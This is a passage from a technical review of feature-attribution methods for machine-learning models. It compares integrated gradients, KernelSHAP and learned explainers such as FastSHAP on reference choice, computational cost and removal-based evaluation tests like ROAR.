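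Morasso and colleagues propose using a point on the model's decision boundary, where the classifier scores the classes equally, as the reference. Their algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, samples points on the boundary and then selects one for each input according to a fixed criterion. The argument for this choice is that every integrated-gradients score includes the difference between the input and the reference as a factor. If the reference is far from all the data, that difference is almost the same for every input, so the scores can look very similar for inputs from different classes.

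A reference input on the decision boundary also changes what the scores explain. With two classes, the predicted probability there is 0.5, so the scores account for the difference between the model's output and 0.5. With a reference whose prediction is close to zero, they would account for almost the whole output.

Even references on the decision boundary can give different explanations. Suppose the lender in the credit example refuses applicants who score above 13. The applicant with two missed payments, a debt ratio of 1 and three years in the job scores 16. An otherwise identical applicant with 4.5 years in the job scores exactly 13. With that applicant as the reference, job tenure gets a score of +3 and the other features get zero. An applicant who differs from the first only in having a debt ratio of 0.75 also scores 13. With this second reference, the debt ratio gets all 3 points. Shapley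 values and integrated gradients agree in both cases because only one feature changes.

Tenure had a score of −6 against the all-zero applicant, so changing the reference reversed its sign, even though each additional year still lowers the model's risk score by 2 points. The sign changed because the applicant has more tenure than the all-zero reference but less than the one on the boundary. Morasso and colleagues want the sign to show clearly whether increasing or decreasing a feature moves the input towards the predicted class, for example when a brain region's volume helps to distinguish healthy people from patients with Alzheimer's disease. To read the sign this way, one must know whether the feature's value is above or below its reference value.

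The evidence for Informed Baseline Search is preliminary. The experiments use synthetic data, and the authors validated the boundary search by checking that it agreed with two existing tools, SplineCAM and DeepView. This is evidence that the algorithm finds boundary points, but not that the resulting explanations are more faithful on real models. Feng and colleagues argue that the application should determine the reference. For a refused loan, a borderline approved applicant is a sensible reference because it fits the question an applicant would ask. A scientist studying what an image classifier responds to may have no equally natural comparison.

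### Can a common reference favour one method?

Even with the same reference, Shapley methods run the model on inputs that take some features from the reference and the rest from the original input, while integrated gradients uses points on the straight line between the two. If the model behaves strangely on one of these sets of inputs, the shared reference can put the method that uses that set at a disadvantage.

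Two invented functions show that this can go either way. The first is $x_1+x_2+10x_1(x_1-x_2)^2$, for data in which the features are always equal. The second is $x_1+x_2+12x_1(1-x_1)x_2$, for data in which both features are always 0 or 1. On their respective data, the last term of each function is always zero, so the models are indistinguishable from $x_1+x_2$. At $(1,1)$ with a reference of zeros, the attributions are:

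| Data | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Features always equal | $(6,\ -4)$ | $(1,\ 1)$ |
| Features always 0 or 1 | $(1,\ 1)$ | $(-1,\ 3)$ |

In the first case, Shapley values use the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which never occur in the data. In the second, integrated gradients uses fractional values that never occur either. A researcher who expected $(1,1)$ would prefer integrated gradients in the first case and Shapley values in the second, even though both methods correctly apply their definitions to the full function.

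A common reference does not guarantee a neutral test, as the objection says, but letting each method use a different one would mix the effect of the method with that of the reference, as in the first example. It is better to choose several plausible references before seeing the results, run every method with each one, and report the rankings for each reference separately. If the same method ranks first every time, the choice of reference is unlikely to explain the result. Another option is to replace the single reference with a shared background sample and compare expected gradients with Shapley values that use the marginal value function.

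A researcher can include FastSHAP in either comparison by training it with the corresponding value function. Its default surrogate has no reference input, so FastSHAP with that surrogate cannot fully match the settings of integrated gradients. The researcher can still reasonably compare the two as complete procedures, each with the settings its users would choose. The researcher should then give each method the same opportunity to tune its settings, tune them on separate inputs, and attribute any advantage to the whole procedure, including its reference or surrogate.

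## Comparing accuracy and running time at equal cost

Even if every method explains the same output with the same reference input, a comparison can favour the method given more computation. KernelSHAP becomes more accurate with more subsets and integrated gradients with more steps, while the accuracy of a learned explainer depends on its training. A fair test measures all of this computation, including training, in the same unit and states how many explanations the user needs.

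### Why equal sample counts are not equal budgets

Suppose a study allows every method 1,000 samples per explanation. KernelSHAP with 100 background inputs then runs the model 100,000 times, while expected gradients evaluates 1,000 gradients. Each gradient evaluation takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, usually two to three times the computation of a forward pass alone, so KernelSHAP gets more than 30 times as much computation. FastSHAP needs only one pass of its explainer per input and uses most of its computation in training, so a sample count doesn't measure how much computation the method needs.

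The total cost of $n$ explanations is

$$C(n) = T + H + nc$$

where $T$ is the cost of training, $H$ the cost of tuning and $c$ the cost of one explanation. For integrated gradients $T$ is zero. For KernelSHAP it is zero unless the method uses a masked-input surrogate. For a learned explainer $T$ is large and $c$ is tiny, so its cost per explanation falls as $n$ grows. A study can show this by plotting accuracy against total cost for several values of $n$, such as 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. The cost axis can show arithmetic operations (FLOPs) or running time. FLOPs don't depend on the hardware, but running time is what users experience, so it's best to report both.

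Each curve should also cover more than one budget. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explained neural networks that predict how physical systems such as fluids evolve. The features were the cells of a grid, and KernelSHAP got two model evaluations per cell or 1,024 in total, whichever was larger. On one fluid equation, its median correlation with near-converged Shapley values was 0.999 with 64 cells (16 evaluations per cell), 0.946 with 256 cells (4 per cell) and 0.050 with 1,024 cells (2 per cell). Testing only the last setting would make KernelSHAP look useless, when the main problem was too few evaluations for the number of unknowns.

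### Checking for convergence

The completeness gap, the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in the model's output, is a check on integrated gradients that takes little computation. For the credit applicant, the exact scores of 8, 4 and −6 sum to 6. With 50 steps and the gradient taken at the end of each step, the scores are 8.24, 4.12 and −6, which sum to 6.36, a gap of 6%. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step gives 7.92, 3.96 and −6 after only five steps, a gap of 2%. The midpoint scores are more accurate here with a tenth of the steps, so a study should report the integration rule as well as the number of steps.

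Individual scores can be inaccurate even when the gap is small, because errors in different features can cancel. Doubling the number of steps and comparing each score before and after is a stronger check. More steps can't close every gap. Stiller and colleagues also explained a yes/no output that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so integrated gradients gave every feature a score of zero, although the output had changed by 1.

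The completeness gap can't be used to check KernelSHAP because, as Sarpong and Commey explain, its regression imposes completeness as a hard constraint. Suppose KernelSHAP evaluates only two subsets for the credit applicant, one with missed payments alone and one with tenure alone. These change the output by 0 and −6. The regression gives the two features those scores, and the constraint then forces debt's score to be 12. The scores sum to exactly 6, as completeness requires, but the correct Shapley values are 6, 6 and −6. A better check is to repeat the estimate with new random subsets and measure how much the scores vary.

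### How FastSHAP is trained

FastSHAP's training has two stages. The first produces the surrogate, and the second trains the explainer on the surrogate's outputs.

FastSHAP uses a surrogate that takes masked inputs and is trained on the original model's outputs. Hidden features are replaced with a value that never occurs in real data. The distribution used to sample feature subsets does not affect the best possible surrogate, but Jethani and colleagues use KernelSHAP's weights so that the surrogate is trained most on the subsets the explainer will use.

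The explainer outputs one score per feature for every class. Each training step draws a batch of inputs and several feature subsets for each input, again with KernelSHAP's weights. The weights don't appear in the loss because they already determine how often each subset is drawn. For the tabular experiments, Jethani and colleagues used 32 to 64 subsets per input. They also paired each subset with its complement, which makes the training signal less noisy.

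**The loss.** FastSHAP uses the squared error from KernelSHAP's regression, with the explainer's output $\hat\phi$ as the coefficients. For one subset $S$, the loss is

$$\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i\Big)^2$$

The loss is zero if the scores of the features in $S$ add up to the change in output that those features cause together.

Suppose the network outputs 4, 5 and −6 for the credit applicant. These scores sum to 3 instead of the required 6, so the efficiency correction adds 1 to each, giving 5, 6 and −5. The squared distance from the correct values falls from 5 to 2. Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never increases this distance, although it can make an individual score worse, as it does for tenure here. For the subset of missed payments and debt, the corrected scores sum to 11, while the output changes by 12, so the loss is 1.

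The training loss doesn't measure the explainer's accuracy, because even exact Shapley values leave some loss. When the subset contains only missed payments, the output does not change, but the correct score is 6, so the loss is 6 squared, or 36. The exact scores have an average loss of 24 over the six intermediate subsets. Measuring accuracy requires separate reference values for a sample of inputs that the explainer did not see in training.

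### Accuracy on tabular data

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on four datasets: census records with 12 features, bank marketing with 17, online news with 60 and company bankruptcies with 96. They ran KernelSHAP until it converged and treated its results as the correct values. They then counted how many model evaluations other estimators needed to get as close to those values as FastSHAP did. The table shows the results for news, census and bankruptcy.

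| Estimator | Evaluations needed to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired subsets | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Antithetic permutation sampling | 200–500 |

Permutation sampling adds features in random orders and averages each feature's contribution across them. The antithetic version pairs each order with one chosen to offset its errors. This pairing alone removes much of KernelSHAP's disadvantage against learned explainers, so a study that compares a learned explainer only with standard KernelSHAP exaggerates the benefit of learning.

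On the marketing data, Jethani and colleagues repeated the test with three value functions: the surrogate, the marginal version and a single reference. The other estimators needed at least 200 evaluations in each case, and sometimes nearly 1,000, so the advantage doesn't depend on the surrogate.

These counts treat FastSHAP as a single forward pass and leave out its training. Training an explainer on 10,000 inputs, with 32 subsets each, for 50 passes through the data takes 16 million surrogate evaluations. Antithetic sampling at 500 evaluations per explanation could explain 32,000 inputs with the same number. The 16 million also excludes the computation needed to train the surrogate and update the explainer. Exact calculation is another option when there are only a few features. The census data has 4,096 possible subsets, so computing exact Shapley values for one person takes only about two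 to three times as many evaluations as the KernelSHAP runs in the table.

Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. On the census data, FastSHAP's average distance from the correct values was 0.0229 with the efficiency correction during training and 0.0501 without any correction. A sampling estimator's error usually falls with the square root of the number of samples, so KernelSHAP would need almost five times as many evaluations to reduce its error by the same factor. Jethani and colleagues compared six versions of the correction on the census and bankruptcy data, and tested different numbers of subsets on all four datasets. But in their image experiments, they ran KernelSHAP and integrated gradients with their software packages' default settings. It would be fairer to give each method the same tuning budget, choose its settings on validation inputs and include every trial in $H$.

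Chuang and colleagues report a smaller comparison on census data with 13 features. SHAP with 4,000 permutations had an error of 0.0021 and took 0.99 seconds per person. SHEAR, a faster method that still computes each explanation separately, had an error of 0.0019 and took 0.014 seconds. CoRTX, a learned explainer, took 0.00015 seconds but had an error of 0.007. SHEAR was both faster and more accurate than SHAP, while the choice between SHEAR and CoRTX depends on how much accuracy the user would give up for speed. The times exclude training, so we can't tell from them how many explanations CoRTX must produce before the time it saves exceeds its training time.

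### When converged Shapley values are a fair yardstick

KernelSHAP, permutation sampling and FastSHAP all estimate the same numbers if they use the same value function, so distance from the converged values then measures estimation error. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which presents a fast method for value functions built from products, compares all methods on the same value function, model and inputs in each benchmark. However, its reported times generally exclude the time spent constructing the explainer. That is reasonable for methods that need little preparation, but it would leave out almost all of FastSHAP's computing time.

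Integrated gradients estimates a different quantity from Shapley values. Its exact scores for the credit applicant are 8, 4 and −6, a distance of 2.8 from the Shapley values of 6, 6 and −6. More integration steps would not reduce this distance. A rough KernelSHAP estimate of 7, 5 and −6 would be closer to the Shapley values, even though it contains estimation error and the integrated-gradients scores are exact. A test of integrated gradients' accuracy should compare its scores with those from a run of the same method that uses many more steps.

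The same problem can affect measures that don't mention Shapley values. Stiller and colleagues measure faithfulness by how closely the summed scores of the features in a subset match the model's change in output, weighting the subsets as KernelSHAP does. KernelSHAP's regression optimises this same quantity, so exact Shapley values get the best possible score among attributions that satisfy completeness, and integrated gradients scores worse whenever it differs from them. On two of their physical systems, integrated gradients could not match the learned explainer's faithfulness with any number of steps. This is a real difference between the methods, but it isn't evidence that integrated gradients had converged poorly.

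Shapley values and integrated gradients can become more similar when a smooth model has many small features. Stiller and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the Shapley values of ever smaller regions approach a limit with the same formula as integrated gradients. On their shallow-water data, the correlation between integrated gradients and the Shapley reference was 0.73 at 64 cells and about 0.9 at 256 and 1,024 cells.

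Comparing value functions raises a different difficulty, because each has its own correct Shapley values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses the same learned-explainer design for all of them, so that differences between estimation algorithms aren't confused with differences between definitions. This equalises the computation but not necessarily the error, since one value function may be easier to learn than another. Reporting each explainer's distance from the converged values for its own value function would help show how much the errors differ.

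### How many explanations repay the training?

Jethani and colleagues timed their image experiments on one NVIDIA Tesla V100 graphics card and eight processor cores. On Imagenette, a set of 13,394 photographs in ten classes, FastSHAP took 146.49 minutes to train. It then explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, compared with 0.92 minutes for integrated gradients and 586.12 for KernelSHAP with a surrogate. The number of images needed to recover the training time is

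$$n^* = 1{,}000\times\frac{146.49}{0.92-0.04}\approx 166{,}000$$

against integrated gradients, and

$$n^* = 1{,}000\times\frac{146.49}{586.12-0.04}\approx 250$$

against KernelSHAP. On CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small images, training took 693.57 minutes. The explanation times per 1,000 images were 0.04 minutes for FastSHAP, 0.91 for integrated gradients and 460.10 for KernelSHAP. The table also includes DeepSHAP, which took 6.01 minutes on Imagenette and 5.39 on CIFAR-10.

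| Method that FastSHAP replaces | Break-even, Imagenette | Break-even, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 166,000 images | 797,000 images |
| DeepSHAP | 25,000 | 130,000 |
| KernelSHAP, with the surrogate's training free | 250 | 1,500 |
| KernelSHAP, with the surrogate's training counted | 125 | 720 |

Both break-even points against integrated gradients are more than 12 times the size of the whole dataset. The CIFAR-10 point is higher mainly because FastSHAP trained on about five times as many images.

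The last two rows differ because KernelSHAP also needs the surrogate here. Its surrogate took 73.22 minutes to train on Imagenette and 362.03 on CIFAR-10. Jethani and colleagues say the training times cover the surrogate "and/or" the explainer. FastSHAP uses both, so its training time probably includes both. If it covers only the explainer, the break-even points against integrated gradients rise to about 250,000 images on Imagenette and 1.2 million on CIFAR-10. Neither case includes the time to train the original classifier.

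These figures also leave out the time spent searching for good settings. Suppose a team trained six versions of the Imagenette explainer with one shared surrogate. If the surrogate accounts for half of the 146 minutes, the total would be about 513 minutes, and the explainer would break even with integrated gradients at about 583,000 images.

FastSHAP explains all ten classes in one pass, while integrated gradients normally needs a separate run for each class. If the 0.92 minutes covers one class and the user needs all ten, the break-even point falls to about 16,000 images. It also falls if integrated gradients needs more steps than the package's default. FastSHAP also scored better than integrated gradients when the researchers removed the image regions that each method ranked highest.

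The comparison with KernelSHAP depends heavily on the software. The package defaults to 2,440 subsets for 196 image patches, so KernelSHAP with a surrogate took about 14 milliseconds per subset on Imagenette. FastSHAP's explainer, a network of similar size, took about 2.4 milliseconds per image. If KernelSHAP could evaluate subsets at that speed, the break-even would rise from 250 to about 1,500 images. The timings also vary in ways that the described settings don't explain. KernelSHAP with a zero reference took 454 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 1,090 minutes on Imagenette, although both experiments used the same network architecture and image size.

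### Training on noisy Shapley estimates

In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) train an explainer more simply than with FastSHAP's loss. They compute a quick, noisy estimate of the explanation for each training input, then train a network to predict these estimates by minimizing squared error.

This works because the noise averages out. If one adds the credit applicant's features in a single random order, missed payments get 12 points when debt comes first and 0 otherwise. Both estimates are far from the correct value of 6. However, a network that sees many similar applicants, half with a label of 12 and half with 0, minimises its squared error by predicting 6. In general, for a network output $\phi_\theta(x)$ and a noisy estimate $\tilde\phi(x)$,

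$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\phi_\theta(x)-\tilde\phi(x)\big\|^2 = \big\|\phi_\theta(x)-\mathbb{E}[\tilde\phi(x)]\big\|^2 + \text{Var}[\tilde\phi(x)]$$

The variance does not depend on the network, so training pulls the output towards the average estimate. That average equals the Shapley value if the estimator is unbiased; otherwise the network learns the bias too. Covert and colleagues saw this with SGD-Shapley. It often had the lowest squared error of the three estimators they tried, but networks trained on it performed poorly.

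Their image experiments used Imagenette images, each divided into 196 patches, and a vision transformer that they had trained to handle missing patches. They measured error on 100 images, using KernelSHAP with a million samples as the reference. The networks were about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, though their training labels used roughly a tenth as many. Even networks trained on labels from only 512 samples made predictions much more accurate than those labels.

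Covert and colleagues also compared the methods using equal computation. They gave KernelSHAP 2,440 samples per image. For the learned explainer, they used 2,257 samples per image to compute labels and the equivalent of the other 183 for training. The learned explainer had the lower error for every dataset size they tried, from 250 to 10,000 images. The allowance for training seems about right. A classifier run takes 17.6 billion operations, so 183 runs take about 3.2 trillion. That is roughly enough for 50 rounds of training on one image if a backward pass takes twice as many operations as a forward pass.

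Ten full training runs for tuning would use as much compute as 1,830 samples per image, leaving 610 for the labels. Since 512-sample labels already worked well, the advantage over KernelSHAP would probably remain. Covert and colleagues tuned the learning rate using a second set of noisy estimates, and they report that the benefit remains after counting the compute for these estimates. They also acknowledge that it is hard to know in advance how many samples the labels need.

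In this setting, training an explainer is worthwhile even for a user who only wants to explain a fixed dataset, because the user would have computed the KernelSHAP estimates anyway and a short training run improves them. But Covert and colleagues found that the method and FastSHAP have similar accuracy at equal computation, so the method doesn't much reduce the computation that learned explainers need.

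Integrated gradients also takes far less computation than a learned explainer when there are few images to explain. Computing labels for the 9,469 training images from 512 samples each, then training the explainer for 50 rounds, takes about as much computation as 6.6 million classifier runs. If a gradient evaluation is equivalent to two runs, integrated gradients could use that computation to explain about 170,000 images with 20 steps, 67,000 with 50 steps or 11,000 with 300 steps. These rough figures exclude tuning, the second set of noisy estimates and the training that prepared the classifier for missing patches.

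### Has the cost gap changed?

The 2026 results from Stiller and colleagues suggest that learned explainers still take a lot of computation to train. Their explainer uses FastSHAP's loss but can handle grids of different sizes. It had to produce 11,000 to 370,000 explanations before it saved as many model evaluations as its training had used, depending on the physical system and on whether it replaced KernelSHAP or RegressionMSR, a newer Shapley estimator. This is far more than FastSHAP's 250 images. Part of the reason may be that Stiller and colleagues count evaluations instead of running time, which removes the effect of slow software.

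In the FastSHAP study, integrated gradients took 23 times as long per explanation as FastSHAP on Imagenette. In the newer study by Stiller and colleagues, it took only 1.5 to 1.9 times as long as the learned explainer on the systems where it could match that explainer's faithfulness. They note that most of their models were close to additive, which makes the path integral easy to compute. Their explainer also needs three network passes per input, because the efficiency correction runs the original model twice. Since the learned explainer saves so little time per explanation, it would take far longer to make up for its training time than it does against KernelSHAP.

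The gap has narrowed mainly between learned explainers and sampling methods, because sampling methods have improved. Antithetic sampling and SHEAR need much less computation than standard KernelSHAP, and *QuadraSHAP* computes Shapley values to a chosen precision for certain models, including tree models, without training an explainer. Learned explainers still need the least computation per explanation, and they can explain outputs with no useful gradient, where integrated gradients fails.

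Learned explainers are therefore mainly useful in systems that explain a very large number of predictions from one unchanged model. Stiller and colleagues point out that few people outside industry need so many explanations before the model changes. The explainer generally has to be retrained for each new version of the model. Based on FastSHAP's Imagenette timings, a company that updates its classifier every month would have to explain about 166,000 images a month before FastSHAP took less total time than integrated gradients.

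## Scoring explanations by removing features

Distance from converged Shapley values can't rank FastSHAP against integrated gradients, so researchers often compare the two with a removal test. They hide the highest-scoring features and measure how far the model's performance falls. If an explanation has found the features the model relies on, performance should fall quickly.

### Exclusion and inclusion curves

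The researcher ranks the features of an input by their scores, removes the top feature, runs the model and records its performance, then repeats this down the ranking until no features are left. Plotting performance against the share of features removed gives the exclusion curve, also called the deletion curve. For the inclusion curve, or insertion curve, the researcher starts from an empty input and adds the features in the same order. Performance can mean the probability of one class for a single image, or accuracy over many images. A good explanation should have a small area under the exclusion curve and a large area under the inclusion curve.

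Suppose a classifier recognises bicycles from four image regions: the front wheel, the rear wheel, the frame and the handlebars. With all four hidden, it gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.1. Revealing one or both wheels adds 0.5, and revealing the frame and handlebars together adds 0.4, so the full photograph gets 1.0. The Shapley values are 0.25 for each wheel and 0.2 each for the frame and handlebars.

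Removing the regions in that order gives probabilities of 1.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The first removal changes nothing because the other wheel is still visible. With $p_k$ as the probability after $k$ of $d$ steps, the area is

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}=\frac{1.0+0.75+0.3+0.1}{4}\approx 0.54$$

Adding the regions in the same order gives 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, with an area of 0.59. Other orders do better on one of the curves:

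| Order | Exclusion area (lower is better) | Inclusion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel, wheel, frame, handlebars (Shapley values) | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Frame, wheel, wheel, handlebars | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Wheel, frame, handlebars, wheel | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Random order, on average | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The second order has the smallest possible exclusion area, because removing the frame immediately breaks the pair it forms with the handlebars. It does worse than random on inclusion, because the frame alone adds nothing. The third order has the largest possible inclusion area but does worse than random on exclusion. Exact Shapley values don't get the best score on either test, because they average a feature's contribution over all subsets, while each curve follows a single sequence of subsets. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) makes the same point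 about insertion and deletion, and uses it to justify searching for a good order directly. An explainer with estimation errors can therefore get a better removal score than the exact values it estimates.

Both curves use only the order of the features, so they don't test whether the scores have the right size or sum to the change in output. Studies also plot different quantities, such as accuracy, probability or log-likelihood, so an area of 0.5 in one paper can't be compared with an area of 0.7 in another.

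### A drop in accuracy may come from the mask

The bicycle classifier handles missing regions sensibly because its made-up rule covers them. A real classifier usually wasn't trained on photographs with grey patches, so adding them can lower its accuracy even if they cover nothing important.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced the model's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained a new ResNet-50 on images damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. So the images still contained most of the information needed for classification, and the original model failed mainly because it hadn't been trained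 on images like these.

An explanation method can score well in such a test without identifying the features that matter to the model. In the same study, removing the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients sharply reduced the original model's accuracy, but so did removing random pixels.

### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researcher computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of the highest-scored pixels with the average colour, and trains a new model on the altered training images. The score is the new model's accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new model was trained on altered images, a fall in accuracy is better evidence that the replaced pixels carried information than it would be without retraining.

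Retraining models on altered data takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets from three image collections and trained five models on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels with three runs each. Even those 120 runs were too many for ImageNet, so the paper used the much smaller CIFAR-10.

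In ROAR, integrated gradients with a black reference image and 25 steps did worse than choosing pixels at random on all three collections at every removal level. Squaring the scores before ranking them, so that strongly negative pixels also count as important, made it slightly better than random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar result on CIFAR-10, where accuracy didn't fall until the 70% of pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients or DeepSHAP were removed.

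However, ROAR measures how well a retrained model performs without the removed features, which can differ from how much the original model relied on them. If the bicycle photographs also show riders, and the original classifier ignores them, a retrained classifier can learn to recognise bicycles by their riders once the wheels are removed. Its accuracy would stay high, so ROAR would give the explanation a poor score even though it correctly identified the wheels as important to the original classifier.

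An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues illustrates the difference. Their data had 16 features, four of which carried information about the label. They removed the other 12 first, which is the worst possible order, and the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly. When they retrained, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the informative features. They concluded that the test without retraining had given a bad ranking a good score. But in their formula all 16 features share a noise term, and a least-squares model generally uses the 12 uninformative features to cancel that noise, so the original model did depend on them. Accuracy held up with retraining because a new model could cancel the noise using the informative features alone.

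ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total size from photographs of birds, without using any knowledge of the model. With half of each image missing, the retrained accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for rectangles. With 90% missing, the figures were 62% and 5%. Neighbouring pixels reveal much of what a scattered missing pixel contained, but they can't reveal a bird that a rectangle has covered.

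Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps from several methods, including integrated gradients. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet Gaussian blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine maps and three removal levels. Averaging neighbouring scores can also remove noise, so this doesn't prove that the blurred rankings were worse. The random rectangles are stronger evidence that a map can score well because of its shape alone. ROAR therefore favours methods that produce smooth maps, including many learned explainers, over pixel-level methods, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the model.

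Finally, the shape of the removed region can reveal the image's class. A retrained classifier can identify a bicycle from a bicycle-shaped hole, so ROAR can penalise an explanation for outlining the object precisely.

### Filling the gaps with better values

An approach that needs less computation keeps the original model and fills the missing regions with something that looks more natural than a grey patch. Common choices are a blurred copy of the image, pixels from another image, or new content from a generative model. Blurring takes almost no computation, while a generative model has to be trained first and then run for every altered image.

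The value used to replace removed features can change how attribution methods rank. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine replacement values on a ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. On both models, deletion rankings changed too much with the replacement value to be reliable. Insertion rankings were more stable on the ResNet-50 but depended more on the replacement value for the transformer.

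A generative model that fills in removed regions realistically can restore the feature being tested. Given a frame, handlebars and one wheel, it will probably paint the second wheel back in. The classifier's output then hardly changes, so the removed wheel looks unimportant. This result fairly reflects how much information only that wheel supplies, but it is misleading as a test of whether the classifier responds to those pixels.

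ROAD ("remove and debias") is a variant of ROAR that removes features differently, which is meant to make the shape of the mask reveal less. Smooth maps still tend to score better. When Song and colleagues repeated their test with ROAD, Gaussian blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

Every removal test uses a value function, because hiding features and running the model gives an output for the features that remain. The choice of fill therefore favours some methods over others when they define missing features differently. For example, KernelSHAP with a black fill explains how the model responds to black patches, so a test that uses black patches measures what it was designed to explain. A test with a different fill would favour another method.

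### One evaluator trained on random masks

The third remedy is to train one masked-input surrogate as an evaluator and use it to score every method. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) recommends this, partly because it requires far less computation than ROAR. A ROAR comparison of eight methods at five removal levels with five runs each takes 200 training runs, while the evaluator takes one. The evaluator also can't adapt to a particular explanation method, because its training masks are random and so don't teach it to associate a bicycle-shaped hole with bicycles.

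The evaluator needs to be trained on masked inputs. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) hid random patches from image classifiers and compared the predictions with those for the full images. Most ways of hiding patches worked well when fewer than a quarter were missing. When more were missing, predictions changed much more in models without mask training than in models fine-tuned on masked images.

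But random masks differ from the masks that explanations produce. Suppose each patch has an even chance of being hidden during training, and an object occupies a block of five by five patches. The chance that a training mask hides the whole block is one in 34 million. An exclusion test can easily hide the whole block, because a good explanation ranks all 25 patches near the top. The evaluator then has to predict from a kind of mask that almost never appeared in its training.

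The training target affects what an evaluator measures, as it does for any surrogate model that takes masked inputs. The evaluator in *Don't be fooled* learns to predict the true label, so its scores reflect the data more than the model. An evaluator can instead learn to predict the original model's output.

### FastSHAP's image experiment

Jethani and colleagues used an evaluator of this second kind in the main published comparison of SHAP, integrated gradients and a learned explainer on images. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32. FastSHAP, KernelSHAP and CXPlain produced scores for a grid of 14 by 14 superpixels, each 16 pixels wide. For the gradient-based methods, they added up the pixel scores within each superpixel.

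The test used 1,000 images. The original model's most likely class for each image counted as correct, so "accuracy" means agreement with the original model. The evaluator, another ResNet-50, made predictions as superpixels were removed or added in the order given by each explanation. The table shows the areas under the accuracy curves, with 95% confidence intervals that extend at most 0.02 either way. KernelSHAP-S is KernelSHAP with the surrogate as its value function, while plain KernelSHAP fills hidden superpixels with zeros. GradCAM combines gradients with the activity of a late network layer to produce a coarse map.

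| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
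| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

FastSHAP had the lowest (best) exclusion area on both datasets, although its interval overlaps GradCAM's on Imagenette. KernelSHAP-S had the highest (best) inclusion area on both. FastSHAP beat integrated gradients on both measures on both datasets, by 0.13 and 0.14 for exclusion and by 0.04 and 0.06 for inclusion. CXPlain, the other learned explainer, did worse than integrated gradients in three of the four comparisons, so learned explainers don't always score well.

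Jethani and colleagues repeated the test using the log-odds of the predicted class instead of accuracy. The methods ranked in a similar order, except that GradCAM moved slightly ahead of FastSHAP on Imagenette exclusion, again with overlapping intervals. When they trained FastSHAP on a quarter of the Imagenette training images, it still beat most of the other methods.

The table doesn't include a random ranking, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. A random order has the same expected area under both curves, because removing a random 30% of an image leaves a random 70%. SmoothGrad's areas are nearly equal on both datasets, at about 0.71 and 0.73, as they would be for a random order. If chance is near those values, the inclusion areas for integrated gradients and CXPlain were barely distinguishable from chance.

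### Was the comparison fair?

All methods explained predictions on the same images, and the test scored them in the same units with the same evaluator. But several other choices favoured FastSHAP.

**The evaluator resembles FastSHAP's surrogate.** Both are ResNet-50 networks trained to reproduce the original model's output from masked images. FastSHAP learns to predict how the surrogate's output changes as superpixels appear, and the test measures nearly the same change in the evaluator's output. This gives FastSHAP and KernelSHAP-S an advantage over integrated gradients, which explains the original model and has no information about how a mask-trained network behaves. Using a separate evaluator prevents FastSHAP from benefiting from accidental errors in its own surrogate, but the two networks still define a missing feature the same way.

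FastSHAP's surrogate and the evaluator were trained on different masks. The surrogate, trained with KernelSHAP's weights, was often given nearly empty and nearly complete images. Jethani and colleagues trained the evaluator with every subset of the 196 superpixels equally likely, so more than 99% of its masks keep between 39% and 61% of the image. The evaluator would therefore have been trained on almost no images like those at either end of the curves, where the first and most important removals take place. Drawing the number of visible superpixels evenly from 0 to 196 would have avoided this.

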